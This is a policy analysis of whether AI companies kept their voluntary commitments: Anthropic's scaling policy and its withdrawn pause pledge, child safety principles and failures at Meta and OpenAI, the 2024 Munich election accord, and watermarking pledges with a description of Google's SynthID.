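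In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, the first time it had used them. It applied them as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. Its tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons, and the company could not rule this out. It also announced that it had "ruled out" that the model needed ASL-4.

On the day of the release, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic's policy at the time did not define ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was "outdated". The spokesperson said that an October 2024 revision had redefined the levels as sets of safeguards, and that the company no longer had to define future levels in advance. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4.

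Obsolete accepted that these thresholds existed but said they were only part of what Anthropic had promised. The company had also committed to "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was approaching ASL-4, but its current policy had no detailed ones. So Anthropic had arguably met the looser wording of 2023, since a threshold is at least part of a definition, but it had not met the stricter wording.

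The spokesperson was right that the old text no longer applied. Anthropic had removed the promise seven months before it released Opus 4, so it withdrew the promise rather than breaking it. The conclusion would be different if Anthropic had already been training an ASL-3 model before October 2024, because the stricter duty began at training, but Obsolete did not allege that it had been.

Anthropic gave poor notice of the withdrawal. Critics found no mention of it in the October 2024 announcement or change log. The company first acknowledged it in the change log for the next version, dated 31 March 2025, saying it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment. According to Obsolete, the main version history on Anthropic's website still did not flag the change, and readers had to open a marked-up PDF linked from that page to find it.

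By then Anthropic had signed the Seoul commitments, which included a duty to explain changes publicly. Anthropic could say that it had explained its new system of levels in October and that the old promise made no sense within that system. But the reason for the promise, that a company should set limits before it is tempted to move them, applies equally to the new system. On a strict reading of the Seoul text, Anthropic was in breach for more than five months. On a more lenient reading, it still fell short because its explanation was incomplete.

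The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked. The chief executive and another senior officer must propose a change, and the board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold it to its mission. This procedure guards against careless edits, but it involves no one outside the company's own governance. The trust also appears to have fallen behind in appointing directors. Obsolete noted that, according to TIME, the trust was to appoint three of five directors by November 2024, yet in May 2025 the company's website listed only four directors.

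Anthropic made another late change on 14 May 2025, when it relaxed an ASL-3 security requirement about a week before the requirement first applied, with the release of Opus 4. Until then, ASL-3 security had to protect a model's weights from theft by employees. The new version made an exception for employees with any access to the systems that process the weights.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic first announced its most important promise in the essay of March 2023, which said it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability "only" if it could meet safety standards. The policy followed six months later. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause both development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

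Anthropic also promised in 2023 to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. Later versions omitted this promise, and critics again found no announcement of the change. Without such preparation, a pause would cost more and the company would have a stronger reason to avoid one.

On 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause. The new version relies on disclosure instead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", risk reports on its models, with outside reviews, and recommendations to the industry. Anthropic's announcement (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Anthropic still has some commitments about pausing that depend on its position relative to competitors, but it no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant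 lead over them.

Anthropic's main argument is that pausing alone could make the world more dangerous. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. Anthropic wrote that if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

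Critics reply that this reasoning helps create the race it describes. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety argued in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* that each company that loosens its commitments speeds up development, which gives the others a reason to loosen theirs. It also connected the change to commercial success, noting that more than a million people a day had recently been signing up to use Anthropic's products.

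Both arguments can be right. A single company may gain little safety by stopping alone, but if every company reasons this way, none will stop. Anthropic's argument also assumes that a pause would not affect anyone else. If a leading developer halted work because it could not make its next model safe, it would give governments evidence that is hard to ignore. Anthropic once saw this as part of its job, writing in the 2023 essay that if AI safety proved close to impossible, its role would be to "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could act together.

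Anthropic had also rejected a version of the competitor argument in 2023. Under its first policy, it measured a model's danger without counting other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Anthropic wrote that if a competitor's model posed a catastrophic risk, that did not make it acceptable for its own to do so. Three years later, competitors were behaving roughly as Anthropic had anticipated, so their behaviour alone is a weak reason for changing the rule.

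Anthropic does not always give way when a commitment becomes expensive, however. In the same weeks, it refused to let the US Department of War use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the Center for AI Safety, President Trump announced on 27 February that the government would cancel Anthropic's contract, and the department later barred the company's products from defence work. Anthropic kept those limits at considerable cost, although a long pause in development could have cost it far more.

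### Amendment or breach

The new policy is a withdrawal by the definitions used for the other cases. No public evidence shows that Anthropic had a model on 24 February that required a pause, and the company announced and explained the change the same day. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months, so Anthropic could legally remove the promise if it published an explanation, but breaking the promise later could have been illegal. There is no evidence that this was Anthropic's motive, but the law gives any developer a reason to remove a promise it doubts it can keep.

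Rewriting its own policy does not cancel the promise Anthropic made to two governments at Seoul that it would stop in extreme cases. If Anthropic goes ahead with an intolerably risky model because competitors are doing the same, it will breach the Seoul commitment even if it follows its own policy.

It is harder to say whether withdrawing a promise before it binds defeats its purpose. An Anthropic board member, quoted by Semafor, contrasted the new policy's flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. He knows he will beg to be let go, so he tells them to tie him tighter when he does. A promise to pause is meant to restrain a company in the same way. It matters only when the company badly wants to continue, so it gives the public almost no protection if the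 company can cancel it then.

The promise had some value before then. It gave Anthropic a reason to prepare safeguards early, and the protections on Opus 4 suggest that it did so even when unsure it needed them. In remarks that Anthropic published from the 2023 summit in Britain, Amodei said he had spent 10 to 20 per cent of his time on the policy for three months, and that a co-founder had spent half their time on it. Few companies would put that much effort into a document meant only for show. Other developers wrote similar frameworks, and according to GovAI these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. These benefits did not disappear in February 2026, but people who had joined, funded or trusted Anthropic because it had promised to stop if necessary lost that assurance.

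In 2023, Anthropic could have promised to pause only if its main competitors did too, which would have been less impressive but easier to keep. It could also have required a year's notice before weakening the pledge, so that it could not drop the rule for a model it was about to train. The pledge included neither condition, and Anthropic has continued to revise the policy quickly, publishing three more versions by late May 2026.

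## Child safety pledges

The child safety pledges that AI companies made in 2024 addressed harm that was already happening, unlike Anthropic's promise to pause, which addressed a future danger. Thorn warned that offenders were using image generators to alter photographs of real children and to produce new abuse material in bulk. This made it harder for police to find the children who needed help. People and companies in the United States had already reported more than 104 million files of suspected abuse material in 2023.

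### What the companies promised

Thorn and All Tech Is Human called their principles "Safety by Design", meaning that a company should look for dangers while it builds a product instead of repairing the product after someone gets hurt. Ten companies signed in April 2024, and Invoke, which makes image-generation software, followed in July. The principles cover three stages of a model's life:

- While developing a model, companies would keep abuse material out of the training data, test repeatedly whether the model could produce it, and work on ways to recognise AI-made images. They would also address a less obvious risk, which is that a model trained on both adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children can combine the two.
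- When deploying it, they would combat abusive content throughout their products, let users report it, and assess their own models before hosting them. Companies that host other people's models would try to keep out the ones that can produce such material.
- Afterwards, they would remove tools built for abuse from their platforms and search results, study how people misused their products, and keep their safeguards up to date.

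Some of these promises are much firmer than others. The companies agreed to "detect and remove" abuse material from training data, but only to "endeavor" to publish child safety information with their models. 404 Media highlighted the weak wording in its headline, *Tech Companies Promise to Try to Do Something*, and objected that the companies were enabling the images they had pledged to fight.

The principles apply to text as well as images. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI Annual Progress Report* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) defines "child sexual exploitation material" to include grooming messages and text that promotes sexual interest in children. A company that committed to the principles can therefore violate them even if its chatbot cannot generate images.

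On 12 September 2024 the White House (2024) announced a second set of pledges, against image-based sexual abuse. The term covers sexual images of adults made or shared without their consent, as well as abuse images of children. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Common Crawl, which supplies data to AI developers, promised to source their training data responsibly and safeguard it from such images. All except Common Crawl also promised to test their models for such output. The same five agreed to remove nude images from training data, but only "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model".

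Only Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed both the White House pledges and the Thorn principles. xAI signed neither. Amazon, Google, Meta, Mistral and Stability AI did not join the three White House pledges, although the announcement lists Google and Meta for other work against sexual abuse images. The announcement did not require signatories to report on progress, so almost all the evidence on whether companies kept their commitments comes from the Thorn initiative.

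### What the progress reports showed

Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended that every signatory report quarterly. Only Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic agreed, according to *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025). The other eight, including all the largest companies, chose to report once a year.

The companies were candid in their quarterly reports, even when they had made no further progress. Civitai, a website where people share image models, reported no additional progress in October 2024, citing other priorities. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, also reported none that October, when it was busy raising money, or the following January.

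In March 2025, Thorn expected the first annual reports in April (Thorn, 2025), but it did not publish them until 21 October. The companies had never promised a date, and some had already published their own documents, so it is unclear who was responsible for the delay, which is a shortfall at most.

Thorn let each company either answer a survey or link to reports it had already published. Companies that answered the survey could also ask Thorn to list what they had not yet done.

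| Signatories | Schedule | What they supplied for the first annual report | Did Thorn list unfinished work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic | Quarterly | Survey answers | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Annual | Survey answers | Yes |
| Anthropic, Google | Annual | Survey answers and existing reports | No |
| Meta, OpenAI | Annual | Survey answers | No |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Stability AI | Annual | Existing reports only | No |

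Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI can say that they reported, because Thorn accepted links. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* promised annual transparency reports from 2025, and the company published one. But the three companies' documents are structured differently from the principles, so readers have to work out from them whether a company kept a particular principle.

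The smaller companies look worse in the report because Thorn listed gaps only for the four companies that agreed to the analysis, as the last column shows. Civitai, for example, was not assessing models before people uploaded them to its site, and it had not added safeguards to every copy of an older image model that researchers had confirmed could produce abuse material. Thorn had asked for pre-hosting checks in July 2024. Civitai replied that there was no automated way to assess so many models and that it hoped to launch a trial system later in 2025.

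A year after promising consistent stress testing, Metaphysic had completed two practice exercises. This comes close to a breach, although only employees could use the company's models, and Metaphysic reported that staff reviewed every piece of data and output.

Anthropic's entry contains a similar gap that no analysis flagged. Every signatory had promised to detect and remove abuse material from training data. A year later, Anthropic was still "in the process of adopting interventions". It was setting up hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and had begun running a general adult-content filter on images collected from the web. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) warns that such filters may miss abuse material. Anthropic did not offer an image-generating model, which lowers the risk, and the principles set no deadline. The late start is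 still a shortfall, because training data is hard to fix after a model has been trained on it.

OpenAI answered the same point in one sentence, saying that it took steps to remove abuse material and other harmful content and reduced its processing of personal data. Google, in a more detailed answer, said it had found abuse material in its training datasets in 2025, before training, and reported it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States. Google also said it had written more than 19,000 test prompts and evaluated over 700,000 model responses in 2024.

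The companies supplied all these figures themselves, and Thorn did not audit them. At least two of the figures are inconsistent. In October 2024, Civitai reported blocking more than 400 attempts to upload models built to produce abuse images, but the later annual report gave its total since joining as only 380. Civitai may have changed how it counted.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's staff and contractors used the document to decide which chatbot responses were acceptable. According to *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the Reuters story as carried by Global News, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. The rules did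 prohibit describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibit content that sexualises children, and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He also acknowledged Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that the chatbots had flirted and engaged in sexual roleplay with teenagers.

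Stone's explanation may be partly right, since reviewers can easily miss a bad example in 200 pages. But the document was meant to turn Meta's policies into instructions. If several departments approved instructions that contradicted those policies, the review process was at fault for not catching the error.

Meta had signed the Thorn principles, which include a promise to combat abusive and exploitative content throughout its AI products. Whether Meta broke that promise depends on the definition of exploitation material. Meta could argue that "grooming" means an adult preparing a child for abuse, which is not a chatbot's purpose, and that its rules excluded the most explicit language. The first argument is weak, because a child may learn to accept this kind of talk whatever the chatbot's purpose. Thorn now lists chatbots that engage sexually with children among the abusive tools that search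 engines should remove, though it wrote that after the Reuters report. Meta probably breached the principle. Even under a narrower definition, it fell badly short, because its written rules permitted conduct close to what it had promised to prevent.

Two months later, Thorn published Meta's account of how it was following this principle. Meta reported that it trained its models to recognise and block prompts that sexualised children, and that it checked responses before users saw them. The account does not mention the chatbot rules.

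Meta stopped its chatbots from having romantic conversations with teenagers and limited teenagers to characters meant for education and creativity, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025). Spokesperson Stephanie Otway admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the new measures "interim changes". Meta declined to give Reuters the revised document, so outsiders could not check the new rules. US Senator Hawley, demanding records in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), complained that the company had retracted the earlier guidelines only once they became public.

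### OpenAI's fault with minors' accounts

On 28 April 2025, TechCrunch reported that ChatGPT had written sexual text for accounts registered to minors, including one for a fictional 13-year-old. OpenAI told TechCrunch that its published rules restricted such content to narrow contexts, such as science or news reporting. In a statement quoted by Hypertext, OpenAI said "a bug allowed responses outside those guidelines" and that it was deploying a fix.

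OpenAI had signed the Thorn principles and the White House pledges, but the White House pledges concern images, so they don't apply. The case that OpenAI breached the Thorn principles is weaker than the case against Meta. OpenAI's rules prohibited the conduct, and a company that finds and fixes a fault is arguably keeping its promise to "respond" to abusive content. It is also debatable whether sexual text sent to a child counts as exploitation material if the text does not describe a child.

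OpenAI has less room to argue that it kept the promise to test. Signatories agreed to "structured, scalable and consistent stress testing", and OpenAI told Thorn that its testing covered text models. Registering a test account with a child's age is an obvious check, and journalists found the fault that way. OpenAI may have run such a test before the bug appeared, but its testing would still have fallen short because it needed to repeat the test after later updates.

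OpenAI has since added protections for younger users. Semafor's *OpenAI announces teen-friendly ChatGPT amid safety concerns* (2025) reported that ChatGPT would send users it judged to be under 18 to a version that blocks inappropriate content and can contact the police in some cases. In December, the company updated its rules for how models should treat minors (Curry, *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*, 2025). It later published a Child Safety Blueprint with advice from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (eWeek, *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse*).

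OpenAI had also planned a version of its chatbot that would produce explicit content. Such a product would have made any mistake about a user's age much more serious. OECD's *OpenAI Halts Launch of Explicit Content Chatbot Amid Risk Concerns* (2026) records that the company suspended the plan indefinitely after employees and investors objected.

### Mistral's models and Grok

An independent test in 2025 also found child safety failures in models from the French developer Mistral. Mistral had signed the Thorn principles, in which it promised to stress-test its models during development, and to assess them and add safeguards before hosting them.

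Mistral reported to Thorn that it had assessed all its newly hosted models for their ability to produce exploitation material. Thorn saw no gap between the stress testing Mistral reported and what it had promised. Bad results from an outside test do not contradict Mistral's report or Thorn's assessment, because a company can find a weakness and fail to fix it, or use a test that misses it. Mistral seems more open to criticism over its promise to add safeguards, because by its own account it had no system for detecting abusive output from the models it hosted. For models that anyone could download, it relied on users to report problems.

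Mistral repeatedly said that work was unfinished because it was waiting for the final details of the EU's AI Act. Its April 2024 pledge was voluntary and included no such condition. Wanting one testing process that also satisfies the law is reasonable, but a voluntary pledge adds little if the company waits for regulation before fulfilling it.

Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced sexualised images in January 2026, and regulators responded. xAI had not signed the Thorn principles or the White House pledges on image abuse, so it did not breach either, whatever harm Grok did and whatever laws xAI may have broken. Its Seoul commitments contain no equivalent promise, since they require a framework for severe risks at thresholds that the company sets itself.

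Because xAI made no such pledge, critics cannot accuse it of breaking one, though they can accuse OpenAI of falling short over a bug that OpenAI said it was fixing. This is a reason to check which companies have signed before comparing their records. A voluntary scheme can also do little about a company that does not join.

### Pledges as evidence in court

Parents and governments have sued several chatbot companies over harm to minors. One suit, against the companion chatbot maker Character AI, was filed on the day OpenAI announced its teen version. According to Semafor, it was the third prominent case to allege that a chatbot contributed to a teenager's suicide. Such cases mostly concern the product's design and what the company knew, and a plaintiff can win or lose them without citing the Thorn pledges.

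A pledge matters more if the plaintiff claims deception. US consumer protection laws generally prohibit companies from misleading their customers, so a state does not have to prove that a company owed anything to the nonprofits that received its promise. The state can argue that the company assured parents its chatbot was safe for children when it had reason to know otherwise. States' 2026 lawsuits over chatbots and minors are relevant to the pledges only to the extent that they rely on this kind of argument.

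Meta's internal rules would be strong evidence in such a case, because they show what staff had approved while the company was telling the public it prohibited sexualised content. OpenAI's bug would be much weaker evidence, because a company that tries and fails to follow its published rule has not necessarily misled anyone, unless it knew about the fault and kept quiet.

### Promising a result and promising an effort

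Most of the Thorn principles commit signatories to taking steps, such as filtering data or assessing a model, but a few commit them to achieving a result. Portnoff and Simpson reproduce one that commits signatories to "preventing our platforms from being used to create, store, solicit or distribute this material".

If that promise is taken literally, a company breaks it the first time any user succeeds. Civitai found 191 AI-generated abuse images among the outputs of models it runs, each of which would be a breach. Nobody seems to read the promise that way, and no company with millions of users could meet that standard. But if the promise means only that companies will try hard, critics need to know how hard, and the principles do not specify this.

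A promise about results can also put companies that look for abuse at a disadvantage, because ranking companies by the number of cases they report favours those that look least. Civitai has those 191 cases on record because it scans what its models produce. Mistral reported no abuse images among users' uploads and no user complaints, but it did not scan outputs. Invoke said it knew of no abusive prompt that had got past its filter, but it was not checking the resulting images either, so it had little chance of finding one.

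When a company promises to do certain work, failure is harder to notice. Anthropic and Mistral each told Thorn that they had assessed 100 per cent of their newly hosted models, but their entries did not include the models' scores. A company that learns little from its tests can report the same percentage as one that delays a release to fix the problems it found. OpenAI had detection systems, human reviewers and a published rule, but the sexual text still reached accounts registered to minors.

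Companies could make both kinds of promise easier to judge by publishing, before each release, how often the model complied with a fixed set of prohibited requests and what rate would stop them from releasing it. Outsiders would have trouble verifying the rate for images because, as Meta told Thorn, US federal law prohibits creating abuse material even to test a safety system. Thorn wants governments and companies to form partnerships in which such tests would be lawful. Outsiders can check some text failures more easily, as TechCrunch did by registering test accounts.

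## The Munich accord on deceptive election content

The Munich accord of February 2024, like most of the child safety principles, committed companies to making an effort rather than achieving a result. Unlike the other joint promises, it had a fixed end date, with its eight steps running only "through 2024", when more than 40 countries were due to hold elections. Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and Zefr later joined the original twenty signatories.

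### What the signatories promised

The accord applies to convincing audio, video and images made with AI. To count as "Deceptive AI Election Content", the material must either fake the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, officials or other key people in an election, or give voters false information about when, where or how to vote. The definition leaves out written text, so it would not cover a chatbot that typed the wrong polling date. It also leaves out footage doctored without AI, although the signatories acknowledged in the Munich Security Conference text that people can use such "cheapfakes" for similar purposes.

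The companies agreed to develop technology for identifying AI-made content, assess their models for election risks, and look for and respond to deceptive content on their platforms. They also agreed to share methods with each other, consult outside experts and help the public recognise fakes. For many of these steps, the accord gives examples that a company could choose from, using phrases such as "this might include".

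One of the accord's eight steps was to provide "transparency to the public", which a company could do by publishing its policies. No company had to report on the other seven by a set date. One of the accord's seven general goals was for the companies to evaluate together how they had dealt with deceptive content, but none of the eight steps covers that work.

In 2024 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, objected that the accord's pledges were unenforceable and included no way to measure progress. An article on the legal site Just Security compared the accord with the Santa Clara Principles, a transparency standard for social media companies. That standard, which the Munich signatories could have borrowed from, specifies the figures a company should publish, such as how often it enforces its rules and how accurate its automated decisions are.

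### What the companies reported

A year after the signing, the Brennan Center tried to establish what the companies had done. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) draws on three occasions when signatories could describe their work:

- In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked them for details. About 85 per cent gave him some information. Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota did not reply, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024).
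- In September 2024 the accord's website published updates from signatories. The Brennan Center wrote that fewer than half took part, but the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024) has entries from 14 of the 27, which is just over half.
- In December 2024 the Brennan Center wrote to all 27 itself, and twelve answered.

Only NetApp and Zefr supplied nothing on any of these occasions, and Warner's office had not contacted Zefr. But on average, companies addressed only about two-thirds of the eight commitments.

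The Brennan Center rated each company on each commitment and kept the company's best rating from the three rounds. The table adds up these ratings, taken from the Brennan Center's evaluations of each company (2025).

| Commitment | Met | Partly met | Not met or no information | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop technology against deceptive content | 11 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Assess models for election risks | 6 | 4 | 11 | 6 |
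| Seek to detect deceptive content | 12 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Respond to deceptive content | 11 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Share methods across the industry | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Be transparent with the public | 6 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Engage with civil society and experts | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Support public awareness | 10 | 4 | 13 | 0 |

Detection had the most support. Model assessment and transparency had the fewest companies rated "met", and public awareness had the most rated "not met". Only Google and OpenAI were rated "met" on all eight commitments.

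These ratings measure what companies wrote about themselves. As the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains, the raters accepted every claim as truthful and counted silence as "not met". Across the three rounds, about two-thirds of the "not met" ratings went to companies that submitted no report. Microsoft received one for model assessment because none of its replies mentioned the subject, though it may still have done the work.

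Some ratings were too generous. Amazon's "met" rating for assessing its models was based on an email that the Brennan Center (2025) later released. In it, Amazon described extensive testing and named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and models' capacity for deception. Amazon did not mention elections, although the accord calls for assessing the risk of deceptive election content.

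The signatories' own updates also varied in relevance. Microsoft reported more than 150 training sessions for political stakeholders in 23 countries, with over 4,700 participants. Nota, which makes AI tools for publishers, wrote three sentences, one about its new customers and two about its general aims. LG devoted much of its update to an assistant that cites its sources, built for LG Group employees. The accord excludes products meant mainly for business use, so the assistant fell outside its scope.

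The Brennan Center called the accord a positive step but concluded that inconsistent follow-through, vague reports and the lack of independent checks made progress hard to assess. In its view, companies could gain goodwill by signing without having to account for what they did afterward.

In August 2024, after reading the companies' letters, Warner had made a main complaint similar to the Brennan Center's. Many companies told him they had clear policies against misuse and tested their products before release, but he found a "very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" in how they enforced those policies. He was also disappointed that few companies gave people a clear way to report impersonation. He did not score individual companies, so his review can't confirm particular ratings.

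### Google and X

Google and X, Elon Musk's social media company, both run large platforms where deceptive videos can spread, but they reported very differently on detection and public awareness.

Google told Warner that it was investing in technology to detect AI-made content and that selected organisations could send it priority reports of harmful material. YouTube, which Google owns, began requiring creators to disclose realistic altered or synthetic content. It labels these videos, more prominently when they concern elections. The Brennan Center rated this "met", but Google's published update doesn't give a figure for how much deceptive content the company found or missed, so readers can't tell how well these measures worked.

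X replied to Warner but sent nothing to the accord's website or to the Brennan Center. It told Warner that its "safety teams remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform". It had a dedicated channel for reporting impersonation and another for election officials, but it did not describe any technology for detecting AI-generated content. The Brennan Center rated this "partly met".

Google told Warner that, to raise public awareness, it displayed election information panels on several services, trained political campaigns and was putting €25 million into media literacy. The Brennan Center also rated this "met". Google's later update mentioned only general support for media literacy, so the Brennan Center rated it "partly met", though Google had not necessarily done less by then.

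X mainly cited Community Notes, a feature that lets users add context to posts and vote on which notes to show, as its work on public awareness. X also worked with election officials on education sessions and practice exercises. The Brennan Center rated the public awareness commitment "partly met" because X described no public education campaign.

X probably did not breach either commitment. A company can satisfy the detection step just by providing "pathways for the public to report" suspected fakes. One option under the public awareness step is a tool that gives users useful context, and Community Notes is such a tool. The Brennan Center generally rated a commitment "met" only if the company had carried out most of the examples in the text, which is a sensible way to measure effort but a higher standard than X had accepted.

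The case that X fell short is stronger. X promised transparency about how it dealt with deceptive content, and it published rules against misleading synthetic media. But it disclosed so little about how it found such media that outsiders could not judge whether the rules had any effect.

### Does a mild year mean the promises were kept?

Defenders of the accord can point out that deceptive AI content played a smaller part in the 2024 elections than many people had feared. The Brennan Center acknowledged that there was no direct evidence of AI-generated disinformation changing the result of any major election. In letters to technology companies, Warner (2026) cited two American efforts that he said had largely failed to affect the elections. Russian-linked actors used manipulated media against a vice-presidential candidate, and a domestic actor cloned President Biden's voice for calls telling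 New Hampshire voters not to vote.

A company that neglected its promise did less damage than it might have in a worse year, which matters for judging the accord. The signatories may also have helped limit the damage. OpenAI reported that it had trained its systems to reject requests for images of real people and had disrupted several covert influence operations. ElevenLabs, which makes voice-cloning software, said it was expanding the tools that stop users from imitating major candidates. If these measures worked, they prevented some fakes that the public will never know about.

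But the year could have been mild for other reasons. Propagandists may have found cheapfakes easier, journalists may have exposed the AI fakes quickly, or most voters may have already made up their minds. If so, 2024 would have looked much the same had every signatory ignored the accord. A company could also have searched its platform diligently and still missed one fake recording that swung a close election. That company would still have kept its promise to look.

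The Biden calls say little about the accord either way, because they took place in January 2024, before anyone had signed it.

The Brennan Center answers the objection by arguing that AI is already eroding the information voters rely on, and that the tactics of 2024 are very likely just the beginning. It may be right, but this is a reason to worry about later elections and does not show whether the companies kept their commitments. One of its examples, misinformation campaigns run with chatbots, falls outside the accord's definition if the output was text.

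Better evidence would start with dated records of what each company did. A platform could list the known fakes it hosted, when it learned of each one and how long it took to respond. Outsiders could test a developer's model by submitting the same requests for fake images of candidates every month and counting how many it fulfilled. The Brennan Center proposed that signatories of any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits.

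An auditor would also need figures on what companies missed. TikTok told the Brennan Center that, of the videos it removed in the third quarter of 2024 for breaking its integrity and authenticity policies, it had caught over 97 per cent before anyone reported them. This calculation includes only videos that TikTok removed, so the percentage would be the same if TikTok had overlooked a thousand fakes that no one reported. The policies also cover much more than AI-made election content. A random sample of videos still on the platform would show far more about whether TikTok's detection worked.

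Even good records of the signatories' work would not show that the accord caused it. Meta's update, for example, includes a rule that advertisers must disclose AI-made material in political advertisements, but the rule took effect in January 2024, the month before the signing. It is fair to count the rule toward Meta's commitments, since the signatories said they would build on existing efforts. But showing that the accord changed what companies did would require comparing their actions before and after they signed, or comparing signatories with similar companies that did not sign.

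### The elections of 2025 and 2026

The companies' commitments expired at the end of 2024, so a signatory that stopped looking for fakes in January 2025 would not have broken the accord. In February 2025, the Munich Security Conference held a roundtable on the accord and the future of AI and elections, with 25 representatives of technology companies, government, universities and civil society. Its account of the event does not mention extending the commitments.

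No joint agreement seems to have replaced the accord. Warner wrote to companies on 16 March 2026 about that year's US midterm elections, still counting the 2024 accord among "some of the only meaningful interventions" against manipulated media, and asked each company to commit publicly to new measures. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, lists seventeen recipients. Eight of them, including Midjourney and Reddit, had not signed the accord at Munich.

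Several of Warner's requests are easier to check than the Munich steps. He asked developers to set up channels for verified news organisations to find out quickly whether a company's product had made a suspicious video. He also asked platforms to keep a public database of AI-made or manipulated media that broke their rules. Researchers could use it to see what a platform had acted on, but they would need their own samples to find what it had missed.

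Companies have since made separate plans. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, compared three of them and warned that people can now barely distinguish AI-generated images from real ones. He also suggested that increasingly autonomous AI agents might make deceptive campaigns much cheaper. If he is right, 2024's mild experience is a poor guide to 2026, and voters will depend on precautions that each company has chosen for itself.

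## Watermarking and provenance pledges

Seven months before the Munich accord, companies promised the White House they would help people recognise AI-made audio and images on any subject, not only elections. They agreed to develop "robust mechanisms" for marking what their systems produce, using watermarks, provenance data or both. Provenance data is information attached to or hidden in a file that shows whether and how AI made it. The companies also agreed to develop tools for checking whether a piece of content came from their own systems.

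The White House pledge covers only audio and visual content, so it does not require companies to watermark the essays or fake news articles their chatbots write. An official quoted in The Star's *Tech titans promise watermarks to expose AI creations* (2023) said the promise "applies to audio and visual content". Silicon UK's *AI Firms Agree Safeguards, Including Watermarks For AI Content* wrongly included text in the list of content that companies would watermark.

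The commitment also excludes content that people can easily distinguish from reality, the default voices of AI assistants, and any system a company introduced before its watermark was ready. It sets no deadline and does not define "robust". It also does not require social media platforms to read the marks or show them to users, although two signatories, Google and Meta, run some of the largest platforms.

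### How an invisible watermark works

An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to an image's pixels. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel et al., 2025) describes the system Google uses to watermark all its AI-generated images. After a generator finishes an image, a neural network called an encoder slightly adjusts the pixels. A second network, the decoder, can later score any image for how likely it is to contain the pattern, and images that score above a set threshold count as watermarked. The pattern can also carry a short hidden message, such as one identifying the model that made the image.

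Google's researchers describe the training as an optimisation problem with a constraint. Training adjusts an encoder *f* and a decoder *g* so that *g* detects the watermark in the marked picture *f(x)* but not in the original *x*. The constraint, *d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε*, keeps the visible difference between the two pictures to at most a small limit, ε. Training also applies random changes such as cropping, compression and rotation to the pictures before they reach the decoder, so that it can detect the watermark in altered copies.

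A fainter watermark is harder to see but easier to destroy. To test whether people could see the watermark, Google asked outside raters to find flaws in pictures with and without it. The company treated the watermark as invisible if the rate of flaws did not differ significantly between the two sets of pictures.

Google also tested how well SynthID-O, a version it offers to partners, survives alteration. The researchers set the threshold so that the decoder would wrongly flag about 1 in 1,000 unmarked pictures, averaged over the most severe alterations. It then detected 99.98 per cent of marked pictures after random alterations. After the harshest combinations of changes, it detected 98 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the best competing watermark and less than 10 per cent for two others. Google ran these tests on its own product, but the results show how much watermarks differ. Ordinary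 cropping and saving the file again in compressed form may be enough to make a weak watermark undetectable.

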